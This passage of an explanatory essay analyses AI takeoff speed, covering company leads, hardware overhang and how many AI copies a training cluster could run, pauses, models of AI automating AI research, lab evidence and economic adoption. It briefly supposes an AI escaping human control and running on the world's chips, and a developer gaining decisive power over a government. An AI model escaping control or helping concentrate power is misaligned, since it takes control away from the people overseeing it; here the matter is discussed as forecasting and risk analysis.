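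Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He still thinks a company that does 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. One reader of the review pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

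Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and that it could do so more quickly if progress accelerates, but he doesn't expect a company to do this. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

Another reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his model "a bit janky". If the advantage depends on the gap in capability, shared acceleration doesn't make a leader less dangerous, but it leaves the leader less time to act before others catch up.

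Measurements of public models can't show whether such a lead is forming. If a leader kept its best models for its own use, its real advantage could grow while the public lag stayed at four months or even shrank.

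## Can cheap human-level software cause a sudden surge?

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that finishes training human-level software could start thousands of copies at once on chips it already has. This stock of chips is called a hardware overhang, and its size is the computation available then divided by the computation each copy needs. On this argument, a surge would start when the leading edge reaches human level, and its size would depend on how much computation each copy needs.

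### Why a later arrival could be sharper

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular forecast that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The forecast's supporters expected cheap computers to exceed the processing power of a human brain within a few decades, and researchers to write the software within two decades after that.

Critics usually dispute the assumption that software follows hardware. Anders Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives reasons to doubt it. By then, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. New algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must run one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably can't match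 a thousand working for ten years.

What happens when AI reaches human level then depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle. If it was hardware, the first human-level AI will need about as much computation as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. The number of copies will grow only as fast as the developers can get more chips. If it was software, hardware will have improved well beyond what was needed by the time somebody finds the missing ideas. The developers can then immediately run many copies, or fewer copies that are faster or larger.

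Suppose a project can first afford enough computation for one human-level AI in 2030, and computation per dollar doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project runs one copy that year, two in 2032 and 32 in 2040. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the project runs about a thousand copies on the first day.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that starts at the pace of hardware progress, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff. This seems too strong. Human-level AI might arrive late because it needs much more computation than people expected, in which case hardware would be the last obstacle.

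Muehlhauser and Bostrom make a similar argument about a "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They suggest that AIs copied across existing hardware could quickly outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a content overhang. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought a smart AI might improve greatly just by reading the internet, because people have already written so much.

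Developers have probably used up most of the content overhang. One participant in the reading group asked why an AI that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers did train language models on huge amounts of web text while the models were still far less capable than people.

### How many copies could a training cluster run?

Hardware and software are harder to separate now than they were in 2010. Joseph Carlsmith points out in his Open Philanthropy report on the computing power of the brain that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A shortage of hardware can therefore delay the software. But the same dependence creates a hardware overhang even if AI arrives early, because the chips used for training become available to run the software once training ends.

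The number of copies they could run is

copies = training compute / (length of the training run × computation per copy per second).

Suppose human-level software takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the estimate for Grok 4, and the run lasts 100 days. The training cluster then performs about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second. If each copy needs 10^15 operations a second, a middling estimate for a human brain, the cluster can run about 58,000 copies. The table shows how much the number of copies depends on these assumptions.

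| Operations per copy per second | Length of training run | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100 days | 580,000 |
| 10^15 | 100 days | 58,000 |
| 10^15 | 9 months | 21,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 days | 580 |
| 3 × 10^17 | 100 days | 190 |

A longer training run lowers the number because a smaller cluster can do the same training. The 10^17 row might apply to a system that needs a hundred times as much computation as the middle estimate because it has to reason at length before each step.

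The lowest and highest computing needs in the table both have supporters. Carlsmith counts signals passing between brain cells, and his ranges imply anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 is more than enough. He thinks most signals correspond to about one simple operation, and that a chip running the brain's algorithm directly would need far less computation than one simulating the brain's cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

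The 3 × 10^17 figure was the median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, when Byrnes wrote. It refers to systems five years after the first demonstration, so the forecasters may have expected the first ones to need even more. Byrnes considers the figure at least 3,000 times too high. But he notes that the site's test is easier than his own standard, which is the ability to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. He also notes that developers might pass the test by brute force with an enormous language model, in which case the first system to pass could be much less efficient than a brain. The number of copies that could run on the first day depends more on what that first system needs than on what the best eventual design would need.

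Even 58,000 copies working around the clock would put in only as many hours as about 240,000 people working 40 hours a week. It would take about 140,000 such clusters to outnumber the world's eight billion people. If the developer preferred speed to numbers, it could in principle run 580 copies at a hundred times human speed. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post that estimates about a million copies, notes that extra speed helps more with tasks whose steps must be done in order, and that specialised chips could speed up a single copy at least tenfold. It also argues that copies have an advantage over an equal number of people, because an improvement trained into one can be passed to all of them.

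Making a model bigger doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies a developer can run. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and trains it on the same data in the same time. Training and running the model each take ten times as much compute, so the developer needs a training cluster ten times as large, which can run as many copies as before. But developers usually add data as well, so training compute rises about a hundredfold, and the larger cluster this requires can run about ten times as many copies. Longer reasoning reduces the number of copies, because it increases the compute needed to run each one without adding to the original training run.

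The training cluster may also be the wrong hardware to count. According to a comment on *Counting AGIs*, another forum estimate, the relevant total would be most of the world's computation if the model's weights leaked onto the internet or the AI escaped human control. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Its whole fleet could therefore run up to 1.7 million copies at the middle estimate. If OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI chips, all of those chips together could run 11 to 17 million copies. The real numbers would be several times lower, because chips rarely work at their peak.

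### Would developers have used the hardware already?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a hardware overhang implausible because researchers would already be running any promising AI near the limit of the available hardware rather than giving up easy gains. Hardware would then also limit how quickly they could test and tune the next version. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion similarly argued that developers would have bought a lot of hardware before reaching human level, because cheap hardware can make up for poor software.

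OpenAI spent over $1,000 a task running o3-preview to raise its score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Developers could similarly run many weaker models together to reach human-level performance. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* lists this possibility as a counterpoint to its own argument, because human-level AI would then arrive sooner and cost more to run, leaving less hardware for extra copies.

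If weaker systems already use hardware heavily, chips are unlikely to be idle when human-level software arrives. Training still creates an overhang, because the cluster that trained the new model can run many copies of it once training ends. But the cluster could have been running copies of the previous model instead, so the size of the surge depends on how much more the new model can do.

Christiano's argument for gradual progress applies here too, since a slightly worse system could have used the same hardware earlier. If the developer could already run 50,000 copies of a system that was nearly as useful, most of the effect would have come before the human-level version. A large stock of chips magnifies the effect of each software improvement, but the effects would still build gradually if the software improved gradually.

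Defenders of the overhang argument reply that the software may improve abruptly. If one insight is missing, systems can't make good use of the hardware until they have it, and then they gain the full advantage. The hardware therefore makes that single jump in capability larger. In Bostrom's third route to a fast takeoff, a last key insight arrives when everything else is ready. One member of the reading group answered that such insights are conceivable but seem rare on a large scale, and that Bostrom gave no reason to think they are more common in AI than in other projects.

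Software becoming reliable enough to be useful could have a similar effect without any new insight. In the earlier 50-step example, better reliability on each step raised the share of finished jobs from one in 200 to three in five. A company would have little use for 58,000 copies of the first system, because it would have to check about 200 attempts to find one success. It might want as many copies of the second as it could run. The change would be sudden only if the success rate rose quickly, and developers would see it rising.

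If the first human-level system takes a lot of computation to run, the number of copies can still grow quickly. A cluster that can run only 580 copies at first could run 58,000, with no additional chips, once the computation per copy had fallen a hundredfold. At the earlier rates of five- to tenfold a year, that fall would take two to three years. The surge would take just as long, so the trailing edge would set its speed.

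### Byrnes's case for a far cheaper kind of AI

Byrnes thinks a missing insight will make human-level AI extremely cheap. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that some other learning algorithm will. By his standard, a human-level AI should be able to start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human intervention.

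Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Like Yudkowsky, he points to how little evolution changed between chimpanzees and humans. People can enter a new industry or control an unfamiliar robot with the brain they already have, often after just a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects one AI design to be equally general, so neither humans nor AIs would have to do separate research to adapt it to each job.

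He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed and also train it from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, it would need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, has millions of person-years of research between similar levels of ability.

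If Byrnes is right, the leading and trailing edges would reach human level almost together. The first human-level system would already be cheap to train and run, so it would never cost more than a person. He expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train one, and that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies. The arithmetic above gives a similar order of magnitude. At 10^14 operations a second per copy, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could run 110 to 170 million copies at their peak, and gaming cards would add more.

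Nobody has found this algorithm despite how much it would be worth, but an idea can be simple in hindsight and still take decades to find. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. But he points out that suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and that nobody has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. He doubts that language models will discover the algorithm themselves, but he is mainly worried about what would happen after the discovery, whoever made it.

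A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that Christiano's arguments for gradual progress apply as much to other kinds of AI as to language models, and that Byrnes hadn't answered them convincingly. By that reasoning, the first versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be weak or clumsy, and other people would notice them and improve them before any version reached human level.

The brain is good evidence that an algorithm for general intelligence can run on little compute. It is much weaker evidence about how long researchers would need to get from a first working version to a superhuman one, and Byrnes's forecast of a sharp takeoff depends heavily on that step being short. Language models have kept improving, so they are somewhat more likely to reach human level before anyone finds an alternative. But even the 16-hour tasks in METR's measurements fall far short of founding a company.

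### From spare chips to a shortage

The recent AI boom has drawn on several overhangs. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Steve Newman (2026) lists what already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. Vast amounts of text were available digitally. Most office work had moved onto computers, where software could take it over.

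These resources allowed very fast growth, but they didn't produce an overnight jump. Newman writes that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but also that it doubles every seven months, which would make it only about 170 times as large by May 2026. By either figure, the expansion took years, because companies had to raise money, make chips and build data centres.

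By 2026 demand for AI computing capacity had overtaken supply. Newman blames AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on a single request. A software engineer running several at once can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI companies tightened their usage limits or began charging by use, and the cost of renting four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, rose sharply. There is also less factory capacity left to switch to AI. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. He says AI is conventionally expected to be using most advanced chip manufacturing by 2030 as well, after which its computing capacity couldn't keep growing at the present rate.

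A chip shortage supports the view that developers don't leave useful hardware idle. It also means AI today looks more like Sandberg's hardware-limited case than his software-limited one, at least for language models. Developers of human-level software wouldn't have a large stock of unused chips to run it on.

But a surge doesn't require idle chips, because a company could take chips away from less valuable work. It could start with the cluster it used for training, then withdraw computation from older models or from some of its customers. It would run as many copies as were worth more than the work they displaced. If a copy needed one brain's worth of computation, which Davidson roughly estimates at $10 an hour, chip rents would have to rise tenfold before it cost $100 an hour, which is still less than many professionals charge. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computation, it would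 cost $1,000 an hour even before rents rose, and a chip shortage could then rule out most uses.

The shortage matters more after the first few weeks. Once a company has reassigned the chips it controls, it can add copies only by outbidding other buyers, waiting for new chips or reducing the computing power each copy needs. Capacity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which is fast by ordinary standards but much slower than the overnight multiplication in the overhang argument.

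The surge could still be sharper if human-level software arrives later, even if every chip is in use, because the software could take over busy chips as well as spare ones. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, a two-year delay would leave about 11 times as many chips to reassign. The stock would grow more slowly if chip production hit the limits Newman describes.

### Would a pause build an overhang?

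Suppose governments or companies stop training more capable models for two years but let everything else continue. At the current rate, computing capacity would grow about 11-fold. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, effective compute would grow by another factor of nine. When the pause ended, a developer could have about 100 times as much effective compute as before, and might try to use it in one very large step. Some people therefore worry that a pause would make the eventual takeoff more abrupt.

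That calculation probably overstates the problem. Without a pause, fivefold annual growth in training compute and the same gains in algorithms would have raised the effective compute of the largest runs 225-fold over the two years. The paused developers would therefore be catching up to where they would otherwise have been, and might not catch up fully. A pause could also discourage investment in new chips and algorithms, which would shrink the overhang, although strong demand for existing models would keep some of that investment going.

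The more serious drawback is that people would have less chance to study moderately more capable systems before encountering much more capable ones. However, they would have had two more years to prepare. A pause is more attractive if safety researchers can make good use of that time with existing models than if they mostly learn from each new generation.

Some people have argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible to prevent an overhang. They reason that if the smartest AIs always needed a large share of the world's computation, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that took up much of the world's computation might be just smart enough to invent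 better algorithms and chips, which could soon make it possible to run a thousand smarter AIs. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data centre uses as much as a small city.

They also point out that racing doesn't remove the overhang from training. If the computation needed to build AI is the bottleneck, finishing a model frees the hardware to run many copies of it. The worked example supports this point, since it gives tens of thousands of copies without assuming any idle chips. It doesn't support their broader point about AI inventing better AI, which depends on how much a first human-level system could contribute to research.

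Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly on safety grounds, because developers don't know how to make an AI reliably care about what they want it to care about, and building smarter AIs sooner doesn't solve that problem. They add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's later conduct doesn't make the argument wrong, but it exposes a weakness in the plan to move fast, because success in AI pays for more chips, which a later breakthrough could then use.

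Byrnes gives little weight to the case for hurrying for a different reason. If a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, the world has long had more hardware than it needs, and reaching human-level AI a few years sooner would prevent very little. His view also weakens the case for pauses that rely on controlling large data centres, since researchers could find the new algorithm through small experiments that those controls would not cover.

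A pause that also limited chip production would leave less of an overhang. Sandberg suggested in 2010 that deliberately slowing hardware progress might help guard against a late breakthrough. He doubted that anyone would want to do it, because the danger would seem remote while AI kept disappointing people. In 2026 the obstacle is instead demand, since buyers already want more chips than the factories can make.

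## When AI does AI research, which cost governs the speed?

AI that can do AI research would move both edges. Better software reduces the computing power each AI researcher needs, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. It also lets the company train better ones. The leading edge determines when this loop starts, because some system must first be able to do the research. After that, the speed depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

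If the loop made progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair will need three months, so progress is slowing down; if it takes three papers, they will need only six weeks, so progress is speeding up. The tipping point is four papers, which would again take two months.

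The same idea as an equation is

growth rate of A = c · (A·K)^λ · A^(−β).

A is the software level, measured by the research labour it gets from a unit of compute. K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, so A·K is their total labour. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, and c sets the initial pace.

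If the hardware is fixed, K stays constant and the growth rate depends on A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates when r = λ/β is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Economists can estimate r from history, because it is roughly the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. (Readers comparing sources should check the definition. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.)

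Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software becomes 32 times as good in about 300 days, and progress keeps slowing after that. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the same 32-fold gain takes about 74 days. The equation then gives infinitely good software by day 82, which is impossible, so some limit that the equation leaves out must take effect before then.

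If r is below 1, progress slows and there is no explosion, but it could still be very rapid for a year or so. Forethought compares a 30-fold gain in a year, very roughly, to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which also benefited from more and better chips. The 30-fold gain would also start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

### Cheaper researchers or better ones?

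If A measures only how cheaply a human-level AI researcher runs, the loop can work through the trailing edge alone. The number of AI researchers could multiply without the best AI getting any smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

The equation uses the growth of research labour, but most published data on algorithmic progress measure the fall in training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose work Forethought cites, distinguishes between reaching the same performance with less compute and getting more research labour out of a fixed stock of chips. Halving the compute needed to train an existing model doesn't double the labour if the model takes as much compute to run as before. But a company could use the compute it saved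 to train a better model, which might do more than twice as much useful research.

Forethought uses a rough conversion from Greenblatt, in which a million-fold rise in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The amount of thinking would grow only 4,000-fold, so the overall gain depends heavily on how much the extra capability adds.

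According to Forethought, the AI 2027 forecasters expect a superhuman coder to speed up software progress fivefold and a superhuman AI researcher to speed it up 417-fold. The coder matches the best humans at programming but has worse judgement about which research to pursue. These figures are guesses, but a gap that large would make the quality of AI researchers matter far more than their running cost.

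Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give figures for comparing the two edges directly. They infer from older research that AI labour grows with capability raised to a power of 0.15 to 0.3, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra index point is then worth about 16% to 35% more copies. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a year of frontier progress is worth as much as having 8 to 67 times as many copies. The cost of reaching a fixed test score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, which would let the same budget run 5 to 10 times as many copies.

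By this comparison, frontier gains contribute at least about as much research labour as falling running costs, and possibly several times more. The exponent is uncertain, though. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it combines two studies of different tasks and different model generations, and that the data are out of date.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model ties takeoff closely to the leading edge. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that the second needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, although he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly this gap divided by how fast the largest training run grows.

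He first calculates the speed without help from AI. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, so crossing the gap takes about eight years. A fuller model that includes more of the bottlenecks human investment runs into raises this to 12 years. When AI can automate parts of research and the wider economy, the time falls to five years.

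Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median takeoff was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the takeoff in his best-guess run, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The fall from 12 years to five shows how much the feedback matters. The feedback also makes the trailing edge relevant, because the model tracks both what the best AI can do and how much compute is available to run AI workers.

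Training has recently scaled up much faster than Davidson assumed. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves three- to tenfold, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. A 10,000-fold gap would take 2.4 to 3.4 years to cross, even without further acceleration from AI. But spending and chip production probably can't grow this fast for long.

Davidson expects the next stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. AI would increase the effort spent on software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

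### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's 2025 reports focus on that next stage and hold hardware constant. The first report collects evidence on r. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought adds that a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggests r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

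Four of these five central estimates are above 1, but none directly measures the value that matters for the loop. The image-recognition figure describes the cost of training a system, not of running it. It also measures research effort by the number of researchers. If those researchers had more compute every year, some of the progress attributed to them came from better-equipped experiments.

The second report adjusts for the shortage of experimental compute and for AI becoming smarter. Its median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had fully automated AI research.

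The simulation starts with 900 researchers' worth of AI thinking for every human researcher at the company. Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It can continue until the software is between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient. The table gives the chances that several years of AI progress, at its recent pace, will happen in a shorter period.

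| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers, especially the distance to the ceiling.

The initial speed-up also gives a rough idea of how lower running costs would affect the pace of progress. A 900-fold increase in labour makes progress eight times as fast, so the pace grows roughly as labour to the power of 0.3. If that exponent holds, cutting running costs tenfold and spending all the savings on more copies would only about double the pace. Falling costs still matter, but each reduction speeds up progress by much less than it increases the number of AI researchers.

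### The AI Futures milestones

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when AI will reach certain levels of ability. AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

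The group revised its forecasts in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

Both men have lowered their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and now thinks one-year tasks would be enough.

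These forecasts depend mainly on the leading edge, because the time horizon measures what the best models can do at all. Running costs also matter because the milestone is defined by whether a company would give up its engineers to keep the AI, and no company would do so if the AI cost far more and did no better.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the step from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed, treating it as a scenario rather than an estimate. In Gan's version, research becomes ten times as fast by the end for the same compute, so the second half of the distance takes only about three months. Halving research's share of compute lengthens the 18 months to just 22. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that the company keeps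 adding chips, and both assumptions reduce the effect of the cut.

### Will experiments hold progress back?

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking, and experiments already take most of the research compute at AI companies. If a company runs ten times as many researchers on the same chips, each can run at most a tenth as many experiments of a given size, so the added researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

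To account for this, Forethought calculates research effort as labour^α × compute^(1−α), where α is the weight on labour. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if λα/β is above 1. If λ/β is 1.4, the estimate for image recognition, then α must be above about 0.71. If α is 0.6, λα/β is 0.84, and progress gradually slows instead of exploding. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction of this kind.

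Even this formula may overstate the benefit of extra labour, because it assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute. If research needs the two in roughly fixed proportions, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, and describe its findings as inconclusive.

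The problem is worse for large experiments. As software improves, an experiment on a model of fixed ability takes less compute, just as running a copy does. But an experiment that must use a tenth as much compute as the best model's training run will still need that tenth, however efficient the software becomes. If important discoveries require tests near the frontier, the compute needed for those tests limits the loop, no matter how little compute AI researchers take to run. The earlier evidence that some of the biggest efficiency gains appear only at large scale makes this objection more serious.

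One reply is that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment. They could make experiments smaller, design them better, choose more carefully which ones to run and waste less compute. Forethought reports that the AI 2027 forecasters allowed for limited compute and still expected large speed-ups from these improvements. This reply depends mostly on better researchers, since a thousand more copies with poor judgement would just try to run more experiments. A shortage of compute therefore makes the leading edge more important relative to the trailing edge.

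Human researchers also seem less dependent on compute than the objection suggests. Researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 team guessed that with a tenth of the compute, their progress would be 40% slower, not 90% slower. But a guess about a tenfold cut in compute is weak evidence about the effect of a 900-fold increase in labour.

Past progress is also somewhat reassuring, because software has kept improving even though the number of frontier-scale experiments a leading company can run has probably not risen. OpenAI's total compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and the compute used in the largest training runs about fivefold. However, smaller experiments became much more plentiful over the same period, and on fixed hardware that could happen only through better software.

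Training time is another limit, because a frontier gain usually requires a new training run, which can take months. Forethought expects developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A version of its simulation that includes retraining leads to much the same conclusion.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is more cautious. It shows that if each cycle of AI improving AI takes some minimum time, AI can't become infinitely capable in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as the one before. After a year, AI is 1,024 times as good. This is faster than exponential growth, but the gain is still finite and comes in four visible steps.

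Some improvements avoid this delay. Engineers can make an existing model cheaper to run by rewriting the code that runs it on the chips, without retraining the model. Each round of improvement can therefore be faster at the trailing edge than at the leading edge. But such gains often have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50% efficiency can improve only twofold.

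They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If two steps each account for half the cost of producing a model, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency. A loop that only made existing models cheaper to run would probably produce a short burst of progress, after which further progress would depend on advances that need new training.

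### Evidence from inside the labs

Most evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures are self-reported and measure the amount of code rather than research progress.

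People's estimates of their own productivity gains are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly fourfold gain in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in METR's survey of technical workers. These figures are also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues find their size hard to interpret, though they think the upward trend is clear.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of AI use by the company's median researcher, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model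 caused that jump, not a cheaper one, although spending measures only how much researchers use AI, not how much it helps them.

In tests of research ability, AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think agents are taking only the low-hanging fruit. If those observers are right, the early gains may overstate what the same agents could contribute once the easy improvements are gone.

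Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By "self-sustaining acceleration" they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. Their test multiplies three quantities:

- how much efficiency improves for each increase in research effort, which is λ/β in the earlier equation
- how much capability rises for each increase in efficiency
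- how much research effort rises for each increase in capability

The loop sustains itself only if the product is above 1. They set the first quantity to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They take the second from how the Epoch Capabilities Index scales with training compute. With these values, one more index point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Their rough estimate is 9%, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents arrived. That is about 60% of the required gain, and they think the figure has been rising.

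Small changes to the inputs could reverse this result. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the first quantity roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's surge in AI use suggests that effort is growing faster.

Cunningham and colleagues' other method suggests a weaker loop. It multiplies the exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, running them would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. If it were 10%, each index point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort.

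In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. METR's guess that Anthropic was recently improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024–2025 is therefore compatible with a strong loop or a weak one. A better test would be whether progress kept accelerating at a company that had stopped adding staff and chips, but the leading companies are still rapidly adding both.

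## Does economic impact follow the best AI or the cheapest adequate AI?

Faster AI research changes the wider economy only when people outside the AI companies use what it produces. A firm will give a task to AI if the savings exceed the full cost of using it, including the cost of checking its work and fixing its mistakes, so a high price or poor reliability can prevent adoption.

### The adoption decision

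Suppose an accountant who costs $60 an hour takes an hour to reconcile a set of accounts. An AI could try first. The accountant would then spend ten minutes checking the result, at a cost of $10, and redo the whole job if the AI had failed. The expected cost is

AI price + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the job by hand.

| AI price | Success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
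|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 50% | $10 | $30 | $70 |
| $10 | 50% | $10 | $30 | $50 |
| $30 | 80% | $10 | $12 | $52 |
| Free | 15% | $10 | $51 | $61 |

Without AI the job costs $60, so the firm would reject the AI in the first row. It would use the AI if the price fell to $10 or the success rate rose to 80%. But if the AI succeeds less than one time in six, it isn't worth using even for free, because checking its work costs more than the AI saves.

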